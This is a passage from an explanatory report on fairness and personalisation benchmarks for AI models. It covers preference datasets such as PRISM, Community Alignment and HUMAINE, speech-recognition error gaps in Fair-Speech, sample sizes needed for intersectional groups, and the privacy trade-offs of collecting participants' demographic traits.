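Some collections record people's traits but serve a different purpose. *STEB* (2026) includes about 2,500 answers from 1,200 English exams by people with 16 native languages, an average of 75 exams per language. It tests whether a model can group texts by such traits, not whether it works equally well for everyone.

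### PRISM and other preference datasets

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied what people want from a chatbot by having 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. Participants reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and other traits, but could decline to answer, and each has a pseudonymous identifier. The UK and US samples aim to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, while 33 other national studies add people from the rest of the world. All participants are English-speaking adults recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and the sample leans White, Western and educated.

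*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) splits PRISM by user, with 280 people for training, 65 for validation and 378 for testing. The model has to predict which of two replies a test user preferred. This version has identifiers, self-reported traits and new test users, so it could show whether predictions are worse for some groups, but the main results are averages over all users. The median user has 22 comparisons, so the accuracy for that one person has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

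Other papers divide PRISM differently. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) splits 1,287 users equally into seen and unseen groups, and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tests on both new users and new prompts. PRISM results from different papers may therefore cover different people and tasks.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, one of two newer datasets that are larger than PRISM. It has 3,603 participants from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median participant made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, so the dataset is much better suited to scoring individuals. About 2,200 of the participants form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

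Zhang and colleagues also show that a dataset can include people and still fail to capture what they want. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, preferences varied widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. English replies from 21 language models matched only 41% of those preferences. If all four replies are secular, someone who wants a religious one can't express that by choosing between them. Asking one model to write four replies with diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%. The team used this approach for Community Alignment.

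The other dataset, HUMAINE, has 23,404 participants from the UK and US. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) used it to rank 28 models. A model's rank shifted by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, compared with 1.3 between ethnic groups and 1.5 between political groups. One Mistral model ranked second among UK participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. Each person gave only about five judgements, scoring one comparison on five questions, so the data can describe groups but not individuals.

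### Speech recognition

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues reported that commercial speech recognition systems made more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers. They balanced age and gender between the two groups and checked how complex the speakers' sentences were. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) note in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that race alone didn't explain the gap, because error rates for Black speakers from Rochester were similar to those for white speakers.

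The companies' training data were not public, so this work didn't supply training and test sets for a benchmark like WILDS. Koh and colleagues considered public speech datasets, but some had too narrow a range of speakers and others contained recordings of people reading aloud.

Fair-Speech is a newer dataset of commands to smart speakers, recorded by 593 paid participants in the US who reported their own gender, age, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background. Herron and colleagues used it to test three speech recognition models trained on other recordings. Men's word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken) initially seemed about twice as high as women's, but the men in the dataset were far more likely than the women to be Black. When the researchers compared groups that differed only in gender, the overall difference disappeared,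 and so did an odd difference between middle-aged groups. The difference by ethnicity remained, with higher error rates for Black speakers.

A dataset that recorded only first language would also have been misleading, because the models often seemed to make fewer errors for non-native speakers than for native speakers. After the team separated native speakers by ethnicity, only Black native speakers had clearly higher error rates.

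Fair-Speech has no children or old adults, whose voices differ most from those of middle-aged people. Herron and colleagues also removed speakers with extreme error rates, because a few unusual people can distort the average of a small group. But this excludes some of the people for whom the systems work worst, whom a 10th-percentile score is meant to represent.

### How many people does a small group need?

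An intersectional group is defined by several traits at once, such as women over 65 who learned English as adults. To estimate a model's accuracy $p$ on such a group to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, researchers need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.05^2}$$

independent examples. That is 385 if accuracy is 50%, and 311 if it is 71.9%, as on the Amazon reviews.

Several reviews by one person are not independent, because accuracy differs between people. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of $\tau$ between people and each person supplies $m$ reviews, the number of people needed is

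$$N = \frac{1.96^2}{0.05^2}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{p(1-p)-\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

With the earlier estimate of 13 points for $\tau$ on Amazon, this gives:

| Reviews per person | People needed | Total reviews |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 311 | 311 |
| 5 | 83 | 415 |
| 75 | 30 | 2,250 |
| Unlimited | 26 | – |

The group needs at least 26 people, however much each person writes. Herron and colleagues make the same point about speech, where more recordings per speaker can't replace more speakers. They calculate that detecting a 10-point difference in error rates between two groups takes about 35 speakers per group, if the standard deviation between speakers is 15 points. (This figure matches a two-sided test. The one-sided test they describe would need 28.) Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 141 speakers per group, so the 593 speakers in Fair-Speech are enough for only four groups of that size.

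Counting recordings instead of speakers hides how few people a group may contain. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports results for groups with a count of at least 50, which appears to mean recordings. Fair-Speech has about 45 recordings per speaker, so two people could be enough to meet that threshold.

The number of groups also grows quickly when characteristics are combined. Two genders, three age bands, four ethnicities and two language backgrounds make 48 groups. Testing all of them would take 14,928 people with one review each, even if the groups were the same size. Testing a group that makes up 1% of users would take a random sample of about 31,100 people, unless researchers recruited its members specifically.

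PRISM is too small to measure accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users. In the split by Ryan and colleagues, 1% of the test users is about four people. If accuracy varies between them as much as it does between Amazon reviewers, the margin of error is about 16 points. Under the same assumption, the margin would be about 5 points with Community Alignment, because 1% of its participants is about 36 people and the median participant made 67 comparisons. But all 36 would have to be kept for testing, and rarer groups would still be too small. HUMAINE has an average of 244 people for each combination of country, age band, ethnicity and political affiliation, but their comparisons are spread over 378 possible pairs of models.

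Petrova and colleagues estimate separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics and add them together. This makes good use of limited data, but it can't reveal a preference specific to, say, older Black Conservatives, because it treats their preferences as the sum of the three adjustments.

### Should benchmarks collect personal traits?

The main argument for collecting users' traits is that nobody can otherwise check whether a model fails a particular group. Without traits, a company also has little idea whom to recruit for more data.

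Demographic traits are less useful than past choices for adapting a model to one person. When Ryan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B, the model predicted PRISM users' preferences with 54.4% accuracy given no information about them, 53.9% given their demographic traits and 57.8% given selected examples of their past choices.

The main argument against collecting such data is privacy, and the risk is greatest for the groups that are hardest to measure. Outside its UK and US samples, PRISM has roughly 900 people from more than 70 countries, or about 12 per country. Dividing those 12 by gender and three age bands leaves about two people in each group. Someone who knows that a neighbour took part might be able to find their conversations about religion or abortion. Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent, checked the text for identifying details and prohibited attempts to identify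 participants, but they acknowledge that risks remain.

Writing style can also connect an anonymous text to a named account. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) tested programs that identify who wrote Reddit posts. When the true author was not among the candidates, demographic traits affected which people the programs wrongly named. A public dataset with author identifiers could therefore harm people who never contributed to it.

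Researchers can infer traits without asking people, but someone who posts a photo on a public profile has not agreed to let a program estimate their race. Self-reports are more accurate and let participants choose whether to disclose their traits, though people who decline to answer may differ from those who agree. Some countries also forbid the analysis of ethnic minorities, as Herron and colleagues point out, citing a French law of 1978.

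A reasonable compromise is to collect personal traits only for the test set, from paid volunteers, and keep the data on a secure server that returns scores by group. The server would have to withhold scores for very small groups, so this wouldn't solve the problem of intersections between traits.

### Occasional users, other languages and change over time

Amazon-wilds excludes people with fewer than 150 usable reviews, and tests of personalisation have similar filters. Ryan and colleagues used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the replies of two chatbots. Filtering left 131 of its 13,383 users, or about 1%. For a dataset of Reddit summaries, *One Adapts to Any* requires at least 50 judgements per person, which leaves 40 people. These minimums make sense for testing whether a model can learn from someone's history, but the results provide little evidence about the many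 people with almost no history.

Language is another large gap. Only 1% of PRISM comparisons are in a language other than English, compared with 66% in Community Alignment, whose other languages are French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus covers six languages but doesn't record its reviewers' traits. Results in English may not carry over to other languages. Zhang and colleagues found that models' replies leaned less towards secular and self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some models shifted towards traditional values in Hindi.

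Few datasets follow the same people for long enough to show how they change. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries agreed to link their new answers to their old ones. A model adapted to each person's earlier ratings did only marginally better than one trained on everyone's ratings together. This may be because a few conversations reveal too little about a person, or because preferences changed in two years, but the comparison doesn't show which. The people who returned were about a third of the original sample and may not be typical of it.

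Amazon reviews are dated, so they could provide a more direct test. Researchers could give a model a reviewer's ratings up to 2012, say, and compare its accuracy on other reviews from those years with its accuracy on the same person's reviews from 2016. They would also need a model trained on recent reviews to check whether the later ones are simply harder to predict.
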